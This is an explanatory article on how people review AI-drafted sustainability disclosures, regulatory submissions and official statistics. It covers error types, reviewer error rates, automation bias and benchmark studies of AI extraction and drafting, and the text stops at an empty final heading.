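# Human review of AI-generated sustainability and regulatory reporting: when it catches errors and when it fails

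## What is reviewed, by whom, and how is a review scored?

In human review of AI-generated reporting, a person checks figures, codes or text from an AI system before an organisation publishes or files them. Companies use such output in sustainability reports, regulated firms in filings to authorities, and statistical offices in the numbers that governments and central banks rely on. An "AI draft" is any output awaiting this check, from a single number to ten pages of prose, and the "reviewer" is the person who accepts, corrects or rejects it. The review is called "human-in-the-loop" if the output takes effect only after the check.

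Much of AI's appeal here comes from the volume of material. A large multinational under the EU's sustainability reporting directive has to collect, validate and disclose hundreds of data points from subsidiaries and suppliers, according to the literature review *AI and Data Analytics in Sustainable Financial Reporting and ESG Disclosure* (2026). Most of those data points are not hard to read off a page, but somebody has to know how each one is defined.

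### The documents

A sustainability disclosure, or ESG (environmental, social and governance) report, is a company's public account of things like its emissions, energy use and workforce. The emissions table is usually the part checked most. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on how people review AI suggestions, used ten such tables from real company reports. One covers Jelmoli, a Swiss department store, and lists 533 tonnes of "Scope 3" emissions for 2020.

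A regulatory submission goes to an authority. Under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, for example, a firm that imports steel or cement declares the emissions from making it, and a wrong figure can change what the firm owes. The World Economic Forum's *How AI can transform sustainability reporting* lists this scheme and the EU's rules on deforestation-free products among the filings where AI can extract the required data points and help prepare the report. Disclosures and submissions overlap, since a sustainability report can be both public and compulsory.

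An official statistic is a number that a public body compiles for general use, such as how many people work in each industry. Survey respondents describe their employer in their own words, and someone has to turn each answer into a code. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2026) describes ClassifAI, an experimental system for this coding at the UK's Office for National Statistics. It also reports that the Australian Bureau of Statistics used language models to help update its list of occupations, with people reviewing the result, which could save more than 1,600 working hours. A model that miscodes the same kind of answer every time can change an industry's employment count, although a single miscoded answer hardly affects a national total.

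### Emission scopes

Some of the most direct evidence on reviewers of AI drafts concerns greenhouse gas figures. These are divided into three scopes defined by the GHG Protocol, the body whose standards most companies use to count their emissions. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions from its own boilers, furnaces and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat or steam it buys. Scope 3 covers the other indirect emissions along its value chain, from suppliers' factories to the use of the products it sells. In the Jelmoli table, Scope 3 includes commuting, business travel, waste, paper, toner and catering.

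Scope 2 causes the most trouble because there are two ways to calculate it. The location-based method multiplies the electricity used by the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions of the power the company has contracted for, so certificates from a wind farm can reduce the figure to zero. For example, a hypothetical factory that uses 10,000 megawatt-hours on a grid averaging 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour has a location-based figure of 4,000 tonnes. If it has bought wind certificates for all of its electricity, its market-based figure is 0, and both figures are correct.

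Deloitte's *5.6 Process for Calculating GHG Emissions* states that companies must report both figures if they operate where such contracts are available. The two numbers therefore often appear in neighbouring rows, and a request for "Scope 2 emissions" that names no method has two defensible answers. One table in Beck and colleagues' experiment, from BlackBerry, had this ambiguity. The AI's suggested figure was right, but participants needed to know about the two methods to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly.

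Besides having the right scope, a figure must cover the whole company, be an absolute amount, not a percentage, and be in tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Beck and colleagues printed the last three conditions at the bottom of every screen. A number that appears in the company's own report can still fail, for instance because it covers only the German plants.

The Scope 2 rules may soon change. According to GHG Protocol (2026), the organisation began updating them in 2022, a working group of about 45 experts drafted the revisions, and its standards board approved the proposals for public consultation in July 2025. The sustainability news site Trellis reports that the responses led the organisation to rework the proposals. One disputed proposal was hourly matching, under which a company could count clean power only if a plant generated it in the same hour that the company used electricity.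 Some respondents wanted this to be optional. The GHG Protocol's chief executive declined to give a timeline, so for now reviewers have to check figures against guidance that is being revised.

### How an AI draft comes about, and how common it is

A typical system starts with documents such as utility bills, spreadsheets from subsidiaries and last year's report. Software splits them into passages and searches for the ones that best match a question, such as "market-based Scope 2 emissions, 2025". A language model then reads those passages and extracts the figure, ideally with a page reference. It then writes a sentence or paragraph around the figure or enters it in a form. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Each step can go wrong separately. The search can miss the right page, the model can take the wrong cell from the right page, and the model can write a stronger claim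 than the figure supports. Statistical coding is a shorter process because the survey answer is already available and the output is just a code.

The best independent figures on adoption come from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK regulator for auditors and corporate reporting. It commissioned Lancaster University to interview 39 people in or close to the reporting process and to run a survey, which drew 103 responses between February and April 2026. According to the FRC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting*, 39% of organisations already used generative AI in corporate reporting, another 31% were piloting it, and 18% were considering adopting it within a year. Among those using or piloting it, 61% used it to draft narrative sections and 57% used it to copyedit them. Far fewer (23%) used it for disclosure calculations, according to the full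 results in the FRC's *AI in corporate reporting* (2026).

The FRC announced these findings under the headline *Corporate reporting remains human-led amid growing adoption of artificial intelligence* (2026). That seems fair for financial statements, where the FRC found that use remains limited, but it is harder to reconcile with the 61%. The interviews explain part of the gap, since interviewees described mostly first-draft work, such as rolling last year's text forward or putting a chart into words. The survey also calls for some caution. It had only 103 respondents, and 44 of them came from the financial sector, which the FRC found to be further ahead than others. Its questions also covered financial, sustainability and narrative reporting together.

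The figures for sustainability reporting alone are a little lower and older. The Conference Board, a nonprofit research and membership organisation for businesses, surveyed just over 60 sustainability leaders at large US and multinational companies. It reported in December 2025 that 34% were using AI for disclosure and reporting, and 22% for carbon accounting. PwC's *Global Sustainability Reporting Survey 2025*, which had 496 respondents in 40 countries and territories, found that use of AI for sustainability reporting had risen from 11% to 28% in a year. PwC sells help with such reports, so it has some interest in the trend, but its figure is the lowest of the three. It also found that for every use it asked about, many more companies were exploring or piloting AI than were using it routinely. Together, these surveys suggest that roughly a third of large companies were using AI for sustainability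 reporting, and the share has probably risen since.

Statistical bodies began using AI early. Choi and colleagues report on a 2024 survey of 41 national and international organisations, in which 46% were using or trying AI for data processing, which includes coding, and 39% for analysis, which includes writing reports. Most did not yet have a policy governing its use. In a survey by the Irving Fisher Committee on Central Bank Statistics (IFC, 2025), central banks were also experimenting with AI, including for finding information.

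None of these surveys measured whether the reports got better or worse. The literature review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing ESG Disclosure Quality in Accounting* (2026) found only limited causal evidence that companies' use of AI improves readers' opinion of their disclosures.

### The line of checks

People in the FRC's study often called human-in-the-loop review essential. Only 44% of companies had made human oversight mandatory. Where companies do check AI drafts, each draft usually goes through several people, and each person sees something different.

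| Who checks | What they see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer, who assembles the report | The AI draft, plus the source pages if the tool links to them | Whether the figure is in the source, with the right year, scope and unit |
| Subject expert, such as an energy manager | The figures, the calculation behind them and last year's values | Whether the figure fits the reporting definition and is plausible |
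| Sign-off, by a finance director or the board | The finished document, perhaps with a summary of changes | Whether it agrees with what they know of the business, and whether the earlier checks took place |
| Internal audit | A sample of figures with their records, and logs of the process | Whether a figure traces back to a bill or meter, and whether reviewers did the checks they recorded |
| External assurance, by an independent practitioner | The near-final report and the evidence the company supplies | Whether a sample of figures holds up against that evidence and the reporting standard |

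The preparer is the only person in the review chain who routinely compares every figure with its source, but what that check can catch depends on which source is used. Scope 2 figures should be traced to the meters themselves or to utility bills, which Deloitte describes as generally the most precise data. A preparer who compares the AI draft with a head-office spreadsheet has checked only that the AI copied the spreadsheet correctly. If the spreadsheet is wrong, it takes the energy manager or an auditor with the bills to find the error.

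Sign-off carries the most formal responsibility but involves the least contact with the evidence. Directors may not know which parts AI wrote. In the FRC's survey, senior staff reported the use of generative AI for drafting significantly less often than junior staff did. The regulator suggests that first drafts are less visible to senior staff, and warns of a possible gap between what happens in an organisation and what its board knows. A director who doesn't know that a language model wrote a paragraph has no particular reason to ask where the figures in it came from.

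External assurance comes late and relies on samples, so it can miss an isolated wrong figure. The practitioner's required checks depend on the law and the assurance standard. In PwC's survey, 37% of companies that had already published a report said they would have been better prepared if they had engaged an assurance practitioner sooner.

The authority that receives a regulatory submission can query it after filing. A statistical office usually has no outside assurer for a single release and relies on its own specialists, sometimes with public comment. The Australian bureau published its draft occupation list for feedback and disclosed that it had used AI. Choi and colleagues consider it a good sign that no stakeholder raised concerns about the use of AI. This suggests that people accepted the process, but it is weak evidence that the reviewers caught the mistakes.

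### Scoring a review

A reviewer can fail in two directions, and Beck and colleagues give each a rate. Undercorrection is accepting a suggestion that is wrong:

undercorrection rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

Overcorrection is rejecting a suggestion that is right:

overcorrection rate = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

The BlackBerry table is a case of overcorrection. The suggestion was right, so the 79% of participants who misjudged it were rejecting a good figure. Overcorrection mostly wastes time, because somebody has to look into a figure that was fine, though a reviewer may also replace a right number with a wrong one. Undercorrection is what puts false figures into print. The errors still in a report after review are its residual error:

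errors left = number of items × share wrong × undercorrection rate

In an invented example, an AI system extracts 1,000 figures, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong figures has an undercorrection rate of 20% and leaves 10 errors in the report. A reviewer who catches 30% leaves 35. If either reviewer also rejects 10% of the 950 correct figures, they raise 95 needless queries. The last row of the table adds a reviewer who accepts every figure without reading it.

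| Reviewer (illustrative) | Errors caught | Errors left | Needless queries | Share of figures judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 89.5% |
| Catches 30% | 15 | 35 | 95 | 87% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% |

The last column shows plain accuracy, and the person who did nothing scores highest on it. This happens whenever most of the drafts are right, as they normally are with a decent AI system. Accuracy is more informative in an experiment like Beck and colleagues', where four of the seven scored tables contained an error and someone who accepted everything would have scored 43%. But an accuracy figure from such an experiment doesn't apply to a report in which one figure in twenty is wrong, whereas the two separate rates carry over better.

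The formula counts only items in the draft, so it leaves out any factory that the AI overlooked. It also treats every error the reviewer spots as corrected, and it covers only one reviewer. A second reviewer who also misses 20% would cut the 10 remaining errors to 2, but only if the two people's misses are unrelated. They may not be, because everyone after the preparer starts from a figure that a colleague has already accepted.

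Automation bias and complacency both raise the undercorrection rate. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Complacency is reduced checking of a system that is usually right. A complacent reviewer doesn't open the utility bill, while a reviewer with automation bias opens it, sees a different number and still accepts the AI's figure. Because both accept the same error, an organisation can't tell from the undercorrection rate alone which problem it has.

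Complacency also means a better AI system may not produce a better report. Suppose a new model in the example gets only 20 of the 1,000 figures wrong, but the reviewer relaxes after seeing so few mistakes and starts to miss 60% of the errors. That leaves 12 errors in the report, compared with 10 for the worse model and the more careful reviewer.

Most organisations could not apply this formula to their own reports. They can count the errors their reviewers caught, but they would need an independent set of correct answers to count the errors their reviewers missed. Beck and colleagues got theirs from experts, who labelled the tables in a separate two-step process.

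## What errors do AI drafts of these reports contain?

A reviewer can find some errors in an AI draft just by reading it. Finding others requires comparing the draft with the source page, and finding a few requires knowing the reporting rules or the company.

Suppose a company's Scope 1 emissions fell from 13,150 tonnes in 2024 to 12,480 tonnes in 2025, and its German plants emitted 7,200 tonnes of the 2025 total. All of these numbers are in the source. The table lists seven errors that a passage about the 2025 figure can contain.

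| Error | What the AI draft contains | What the reviewer needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscopied digit | "12,840 tonnes" | The source page |
| Wrong year or scope | "13,150 tonnes", the 2024 figure | The source page, including its column headings |
| Rule error | "7,200 tonnes", which covers only Germany | Knowledge of the reporting rules, plus the source |
| Wrong unit or sum | "12,480 kilograms", or "a fall of 9%" | For the sum, the draft alone if it gives both years; for the unit, the source |
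| Invented source | A reference to a government table of emission factors that does not exist | A search for the cited document |
| Unsupported claim | "thanks to more efficient boilers", when the source gives no reason | The whole source |
| Omission | Nothing about a plant the company bought in March | Knowledge of the company, or a list of its sites |

The miscalculated percentage is the only error a reviewer can reliably catch from the draft alone. Recalculating it gives a fall of 5.1%, not 9%. An energy manager, who knows roughly what a factory emits, might also find the figure in kilograms odd, but most readers wouldn't know what amount to expect.

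A reviewer in a hurry might check a figure by searching for it in the source PDF. This would catch 12,840, which isn't in the PDF, but not 13,150 or 7,200, which are. The reviewer could spot the wrong year from the column heading, but a heading that reads "Germany" helps only if the reviewer knows that the figure must cover the whole company. Software that links each extracted figure to its evidence, as *Scope3Trace* (2026) does, helps reviewers find the right page faster, but they still need to know what the figure must cover.

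Unsupported claims take longer to check than wrong numbers. A reviewer can catch a wrong number by checking one cell in a table, but to confirm that a source never mentions boilers, for example, they have to read all of it or trust a keyword search. Invented sources are quicker to check, since a reviewer who looks for the document will usually discover within minutes that it doesn't exist, yet organisations have published reports that cite such documents. The error is harder to spot when the document is real but doesn't contain the cited fact.

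An AI draft may omit something that is in the source, which a reviewer will find by reading the whole source. It may also omit something that the source itself lacks, such as a new plant, and comparing the two documents won't reveal that.

### How often the errors occur

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest breakdown of these errors in *ESG-Bench*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 270 questions about 94 company reports. For each question, the model had to give an answer, cite a page number, and state whether the information came from text, a table or a graphic. Two annotators, PhD students in economics, sustainability or related fields, judged each answer independently, and a third settled disagreements.

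They found 46.7% of the answers correct. Another 34.8% were incomplete, meaning partly accurate but missing key information. In 15.6% the model "hallucinated", including something the report did not support. In the remaining 3.0% it replied "Not provided" although the report contained the answer.

Omissions, counting both incomplete and missed answers, were therefore more than twice as common as hallucinations. A reviewer who checks every statement in a draft against the cited page has a good chance of finding the hallucinations, but could pass most of the incomplete answers because what they do contain is true.

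The percentages probably overstate the error rate for simple extraction, because Sun and colleagues deliberately varied the wording of their questions to provoke hallucinations. Some questions also asked for a description or a breakdown, which leaves more room for an incomplete answer than a request for one number. Even trained annotators with the source in front of them sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was right. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 69% to 87% across three groups.

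ESG-Bench also includes a separate collection of 25,516 hallucinated answers and 1,358 correct ones, which is meant to help researchers train and test models that hallucinate less. The ratio of hallucinated to correct answers in this collection is not an error rate.

Sun and colleagues tested three small models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), on 300 questions, each paired with a passage from a report. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. For 158 of the questions, the passage did not contain the answer, and the right response was "Not provided". Before any extra training, the models got 82% to 84% of these right, so they gave an answer to about one unanswerable question in six.

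The researchers then trained the models to work in four steps: identify the topic, find the relevant passages, decide whether they answer the question, and then respond. This raised overall accuracy from 71–81% to 90–96%. Training on correct answers without the steps had mixed effects. Mistral's accuracy rose from 84% to 97% on the unanswerable questions but fell from 77% to 61% on the answerable ones. A report drafted by this version of Mistral would contain fewer invented figures, but more gaps and mistakes elsewhere for the reviewer to deal with.

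### When the system has to find the passage itself

In practice, the AI system usually has to search for the right passage before it can answer. *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saad, Borrelli and colleagues, 2026) tested this setup with seven open models, which anyone can download and run. It used 498 reports that EU-listed companies published between 2010 and 2024, split into about 259,000 overlapping passages. For each of 100 questions, the system found the single best-matching passage and gave it to the model with an instruction to answer only from that passage.

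Their two most relevant scores here, faithfulness and factual correctness, run from 0 to 1. Faithfulness measures how far the retrieved passage supports the claims in the answer. Factual correctness measures how well the answer matches a reference answer.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30) | 0.822 | 0.387 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (8) | 0.796 | 0.405 |
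| Gemma 4 E2B (2) | 0.784 | 0.423 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 0.776 | 0.427 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 0.719 | 0.449 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (4) | 0.625 | 0.402 |
| Ministral 3 (8) | 0.607 | 0.405 |

The most faithful model was also the least correct. Saad and colleagues suggest that using a compressed version of GLM-4.7-Flash may partly explain this. But any model can score high on faithfulness and low on correctness if its answers stick closely to the wrong passage. The retrieved passages were nearly always on topic, but they contained only about 60% of the information in the reference answers. Because the collection held 15 years of reports, the system could retrieve a passage on the right topic from the wrong year, although the researchers did not count how often this happened. A reviewer who saw only the retrieved passage would not notice this error.

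An answer can get a low correctness score without containing a false statement, so the low scores do not mean that more than half of the answers were false. The score combines the share of the answer that is in the reference with the share of the reference that is in the answer. Suppose the reference contains two facts, and a model gives one of them plus three other true facts. A quarter of the answer matches the reference, and the answer covers half of the reference, so the score is 0.33.

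Qwen3 wrote the questions and reference answers and scored the results, but it was also one of the seven models tested. It ranked first on factual correctness, and Saad and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may have inflated its score. The absolute numbers therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between faithfulness and correctness is still a useful warning that a source check can miss errors.

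### Errors that remain in a stronger system

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate system called ESGAgent, described in *Advancing ESG Intelligence*. A planning model splits a job into steps and assigns them to specialised components that search documents, browse the web, run calculations and draw charts. Most of the system runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash model.

In its first test, ESGAgent correctly answered 84% of 246 questions that each had one correct answer. It got 90% right on the 132 questions from practice material for a professional certificate in ESG investing, and 77% on the other 114, which required several steps and often came with attached files. It also scored 77% on the 61 questions that involved calculation or financial modelling, getting 14 wrong even though it could run code to do the sums.

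The second test is closer to an AI draft because the system wrote whole ESG reports. ESGAgent's reports averaged seven pages and 38 citations, and the cited document supported the statement in 93% of cases. For four commercial research tools, the share ranged from 73% (Perplexity) to 89% (GPT-5.2). These percentages come from automated scoring that no human experts checked. If they are accurate, a typical ESGAgent report still contains nearly three unsupported citations, and a typical Perplexity report contains about six.

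Zhao and colleagues warn that the system may still write plausible but false statements and miscalculate complex financial ratios. They advise people to check the source documents by hand when a company's disclosures are vague or don't follow a standard format.

One of the ESGAgent paper's own demonstrations includes a plausible falsehood. A practice question asked how Daniel Stinner's employer, an agency called Lopse Ratings, should weight environmental, social and governance factors. ESGAgent's research component treated "Lopse" as a misspelling of Scope Ratings, a real agency. It then identified Stinner as probably a researcher named W. Stinner, and cited his work on the nitrogen cycle and crop yields as a basis for the metrics that rating agencies use. All of this went into a tidy report with references. The weights it found at Scope matched the correct option, so the question counted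 as a success.

### Why an accuracy score is not a report's error rate

The Stinner case shows one reason. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, usually scores only the final answer, so it can miss errors in the surrounding sentences that a published report would contain. It can also overstate errors by marking down an answer for leaving out a detail the report didn't need.

The more figures a table contains, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If an AI system gets each figure right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, a table of 100 figures has only a 37% chance of being entirely correct (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Such a table contains one error on average, which a company told that the system is "99% accurate" may not expect.

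GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI, shows the same effect on long documents. It covers 100 professional PDFs with 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra managed this on 33.2% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on 26.2%. With about 13 criteria per document, a model that had a 92% chance of meeting each one independently would still give flawed answers on about two thirds of tasks, which is roughly GPT-6 Astra's result.

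The mix of errors also differs between a test and a report. Sustainability reports repeat many simple figures from year to year, while benchmark designers tend to look for questions that models get wrong. None of the three sustainability tests above gives a separate rate for figures from the wrong year or for rule errors, so a company can't use an overall score to work out how many of its errors a source check would find and how many need an expert.

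### What newer models change

GPT-4o's 15.6% hallucination rate describes a model from 2024 and is not a reliable estimate of what a company would get today. Zhao and colleagues also gave their question set to models without ESGAgent's tools, which allows a partial comparison with later models. GPT-4o got 73% right, the later GPT-5.4 got 76%, and Gemini 3 Flash got 81%. The differences were larger on calculation, where the scores were 54%, 61% and 70%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which none of the three sustainability tests covers.

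More recent figures exist for a narrower question, which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the guessing rate (which the firm calls the hallucination rate) as follows:

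guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate varies widely among the leading models. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, both had rates of 4%. Carbon also had the highest overall score on the test in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), though Google had released it only to selected users by then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken first place.

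The guessing rate leaves out the questions a model answered correctly, so a high rate doesn't mean that most of its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions and gave a partial answer or none on about 9%. Its guessing rate works out at roughly 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

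By comparison, a hypothetical cautious model that answers only 60% of the questions correctly, and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest, would be wrong on fewer than 2% of all questions and leave about 38% partly or wholly unanswered. Many reviewers would prefer this model for a regulatory submission, because a field marked "not found" prompts someone to look for the figure, while a plausible false figure does not. This advantage disappears if the model is writing prose and skips the topic, because nothing then marks the omission.

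These rates do not apply directly to reporting, because the test measures recall from memory, while a reporting system provides the model with documents. The closest equivalent in reporting is a failed search, where the model can either state that the figure is missing or supply one from memory. A model that often guesses on general questions may well guess here too, but the sustainability tests have not checked this for the current models.

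The trend is also uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was higher, at 59%, but it isn't strictly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

Newer models can still omit important information. On a set of questions about software code, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor, and Artificial Analysis found that it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. This is weak evidence about sustainability drafts because the questions didn't cover emissions reporting, but it suggests that a company switching to a newer model should test again for missing content as well as false statements.

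## How do organisations arrange the human check?

An organisation that uses AI drafts has to decide who checks them, what the reviewer compares them with, and which cases go to someone with more expertise. Few have published these decisions in detail. The fullest account comes from a research project on emissions figures, and most of the others concern drug submissions and environmental permits.

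### Sending disputed reports to experts

In *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) set out to build a "gold standard", a set of emissions figures reliable enough to test people and AI systems against. The team, from LMU Munich and Germany's central bank, the Deutsche Bundesbank, took 139 reports by 132 companies from an archive the Bundesbank maintains. Beck and colleagues later used ten of the team's tables in their experiment on reviewers.

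GPT-4 made the first attempt at extracting emissions figures from each report. Software found the three pages that best matched a question about total emissions, added the pages before and after each one, and passed the text to the model. GPT-4 had to return four figures (Scope 1, location-based Scope 2, market-based Scope 2 and Scope 3) for every year from 2013 to 2022. Each report therefore had 40 entries, most of them blank because few reports go back that far.

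People then checked the results in up to three rounds:

1. Two non-experts, out of a group of seven, checked each report separately. They saw GPT-4's value for each entry and marked the value and the unit as right or wrong. If something was wrong, they picked a reason from a list of seven and entered a correction. They could also add figures that GPT-4 had missed.
2. Two pairs of experts in environmental accounting, economics or finance looked at the 56 reports that the first round had left in doubt. The pairs worked separately and agreed on everything in 28 of them.
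3. All four experts met to discuss the other 28 reports, and they settled every disagreement.

A report went to experts in a second round if the two non-experts gave different verdicts on even one value or unit, or if either flagged an entry or the whole report as unclear. The experts received the whole report with the disputed rows highlighted. The remaining 83 reports, 60% of the total, never went to an expert. The process was designed largely to save expert time, which was scarce.

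The rule compared only the non-experts' verdicts, not their corrections. Suppose GPT-4 extracts 13,150 tonnes, and one non-expert corrects it to 12,480 and the other to 12,840. Both marked the value as wrong, so they count as agreeing, and the report can skip the experts even though at least one correction is false. Beck, Steinberg and colleagues resolved these conflicts by inspecting the corrections themselves and choosing the right value. A company that copied the rule without this step would have no way to decide between the corrections.

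The non-experts knew nothing about environmental accounting when they started, so the project depended heavily on written rules. A figure had to meet the usual conditions on scope, coverage and units, and it had to be a total rather than a subcategory. The guidelines also settled some ambiguous cases. For example, if a report gave a Scope 2 figure without naming the method, reviewers had to record it as location-based. The non-experts attended two training sessions and did practice reports in between, which the team then discussed with them.

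Even so, the experts disagreed with one another about half of the reports they saw. Andreas Dimmelmeier, one of the researchers, attributed the hardest cases to inconsistent reporting protocols, missing context and incomplete disclosures by companies, according to LMU's *AI and climate change* (2025). A reviewer can't resolve these problems by reading more carefully. An outside researcher has to make a judgement, whereas a company checking its own report can at least ask the person who compiled the figure.

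### How much agreement between reviewers proves

The experts agreed with the value from one of the two non-experts in 97% of cases and entered a different value in the rest. This suggests that at least one of the non-experts had usually found the right answer already, and that the experts' main job was to choose between the two values.

The 97% doesn't measure how often the non-experts were right. When two of them entered different values for the same figure, at most one could be right, so at most half their answers on those entries were correct. The experts had also seen both answers, along with GPT-4's, and were told to decide which non-expert was correct and to supply a new value only if neither was. Starting from two candidates may make people less likely to find a third. Beck, Steinberg and colleagues also don't say whether the 97% includes blank entries, on which agreement is easier.

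Blank entries make up most of the dataset. Only 70 of the 139 reports contained any figure that met the rules, and these had 9.2 figures each on average, so about 640 of the 5,646 entries (11%) contain a figure. Some of the 83 reports that did not go to the experts may therefore have been settled earlier because both non-experts correctly found nothing in them. The paper doesn't report how many, but anyone could calculate this from the published data, *Gold Standard and Annotation Dataset for CO2 Emissions Annotation*, which includes the answers from every stage.

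A more serious weakness is that the project treated agreement between two non-experts as proof that a figure was right. Both had seen GPT-4's value before judging it, an arrangement known as dependent verification, so the same plausible mistake could mislead both. Beck, Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how strongly reviewers tended to confirm GPT-4's value or a colleague's decision. They advise anyone in doubt to use only the reports that experts reviewed.

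In an invented example, GPT-4 gets 100 figures wrong, and each of two non-experts accepts 20 of them. The table compares the results when the non-experts' mistakes are unrelated with the results when both accept the same 20.

| Outcome for the 100 wrong figures | Unrelated mistakes | Same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers catch the error | 64 | 80 |
| They disagree, so an expert decides | 32 | 0 |
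| Both accept the error | 4 | 20 |

The two reviewers are equally good in both columns, but five times as many errors remain in the second column. That arrangement also looks better to a manager, because the reviewers never disagree and the experts have nothing to do. A low escalation rate can therefore mean that the AI draft was good or that the reviewers are missing the same errors.

There is some reason to expect the second column to be closer to reality. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research on labelling text, which found that mistakes tend to be more systematic when people correct a machine's suggestions than when they work from scratch. They also caution that studies may overestimate quality if they judge it by agreement between reviewers who all saw the same suggestions. The true overlap in the emissions project is unknown because nobody rechecked the 83 reports.

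The flag for unclear entries offers some protection, because a report goes to the experts if even one reviewer has doubts. But it works only if a reviewer notices the problem. If both non-experts think a figure covers the whole company when it covers only the German plants, the flag does little. Neither safeguard would help with a figure that GPT-4 missed and both non-experts failed to add.

### One reviewer for thousands of pages

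Drug companies face a different problem, because their AI drafts are long documents that summarise a great deal of evidence. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must submit an Investigational New Drug application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Part of the application summarises the nonclinical studies, which are laboratory and animal research on what the drug does, how the body processes it and whether it is toxic.

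*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoIND, a tool owned by the software company Weave that drafted these summaries using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers used it to redraft the summaries for two applications that the pharmaceutical company Takeda had written by hand and the FDA had cleared. They used five study reports from each application to adjust the tool's instructions, and excluded those reports from the quality assessment.

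| | Application from 2021 | Application from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | 61 reports, 18,870 pages | 58 reports, 11,425 pages |
| Time for the AI's first draft | 3.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Estimated time by hand | about 100 hours | about 100 hours |
| Overall quality score | 69.6% | 77.9% |
| Correctness, in every section | above 89% | above 89% |
| Completeness, toxicology section | 32% | 59% |
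| Emphasis, toxicology section | 6.7% | 37% |

The main result is a 97% reduction in drafting time with AutoIND. The researchers timed AutoIND, but the 100 hours for manual drafting is an estimate based on the experience of Takeda's writers. The 97% covers only the first draft, not the time a person would need to correct it. Eser and colleagues expect AI to keep its advantage through later revisions, but they didn't measure this. They may be right, since a reviewer could spend 90 hours correcting either draft and still finish sooner than a writer working by hand.

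A single regulatory writer with at least six years' experience rated each draft on seven qualities: correctness, completeness, consistency, conciseness, clarity, lack of redundancy, and emphasis on the most important findings. The writer scored several sub-criteria for each quality from 0 (not present) to 3 (fully compliant with regulatory expectations), and the draft's quality score is the total as a percentage of the highest possible total. A 2 means "acceptable", so a draft rated acceptable on every sub-criterion would get 67%. The draft for the 2021 application scored barely more than that.

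A score of 69.6% therefore doesn't mean that 69.6% of the statements were true. Nor do the scores support the study's conclusion that 10–25% of the content needed revision. That conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the study's finding that 70–80% of cases needed cutting, because the drafts were three to five times as wordy as those by experts.

The claim that the drafts contained no critical errors is also doubtful. The researchers defined a critical error in advance as a misstatement or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets the drug's safety, efficacy or compliance. Their two examples were omitting the mandatory analysis of dose formulations, which checks that the animals received the intended dose, and misattributing a NOAEL (no observed adverse effect level), the highest dose at which a study found no harm. But AutoIND omitted the dose-formulation analysis every time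 it was required, and it assigned NOAELs to in-vitro studies, which use cells or tissue and can't produce one.

Eser and colleagues don't explain why these errors failed to qualify. Their expert panel judged that no single error would necessarily prevent regulatory acceptance, but that together the errors required expert intervention. A second assessor might have settled the matter, and the researchers acknowledge that relying on a single assessor could have biased the results. Takeda and Weave funded the study, and most of the researchers worked for one of them.

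The missing analysis also shows what a reviewer can overlook by starting from the draft. Spending one minute on each of the 18,870 source pages would take 314 hours, so nobody will check the draft against all of them. Writers who work by hand don't read every page closely either, since 100 hours allows them about 19 seconds per page. But they have to plan what the summary should contain, and a reviewer who only confirms the statements in an AI draft skips that step. A checklist of required contents would help, and the researchers' proposed workflow includes a completeness check as well as tracing statements to their sources.

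### Counting the reviewer's time

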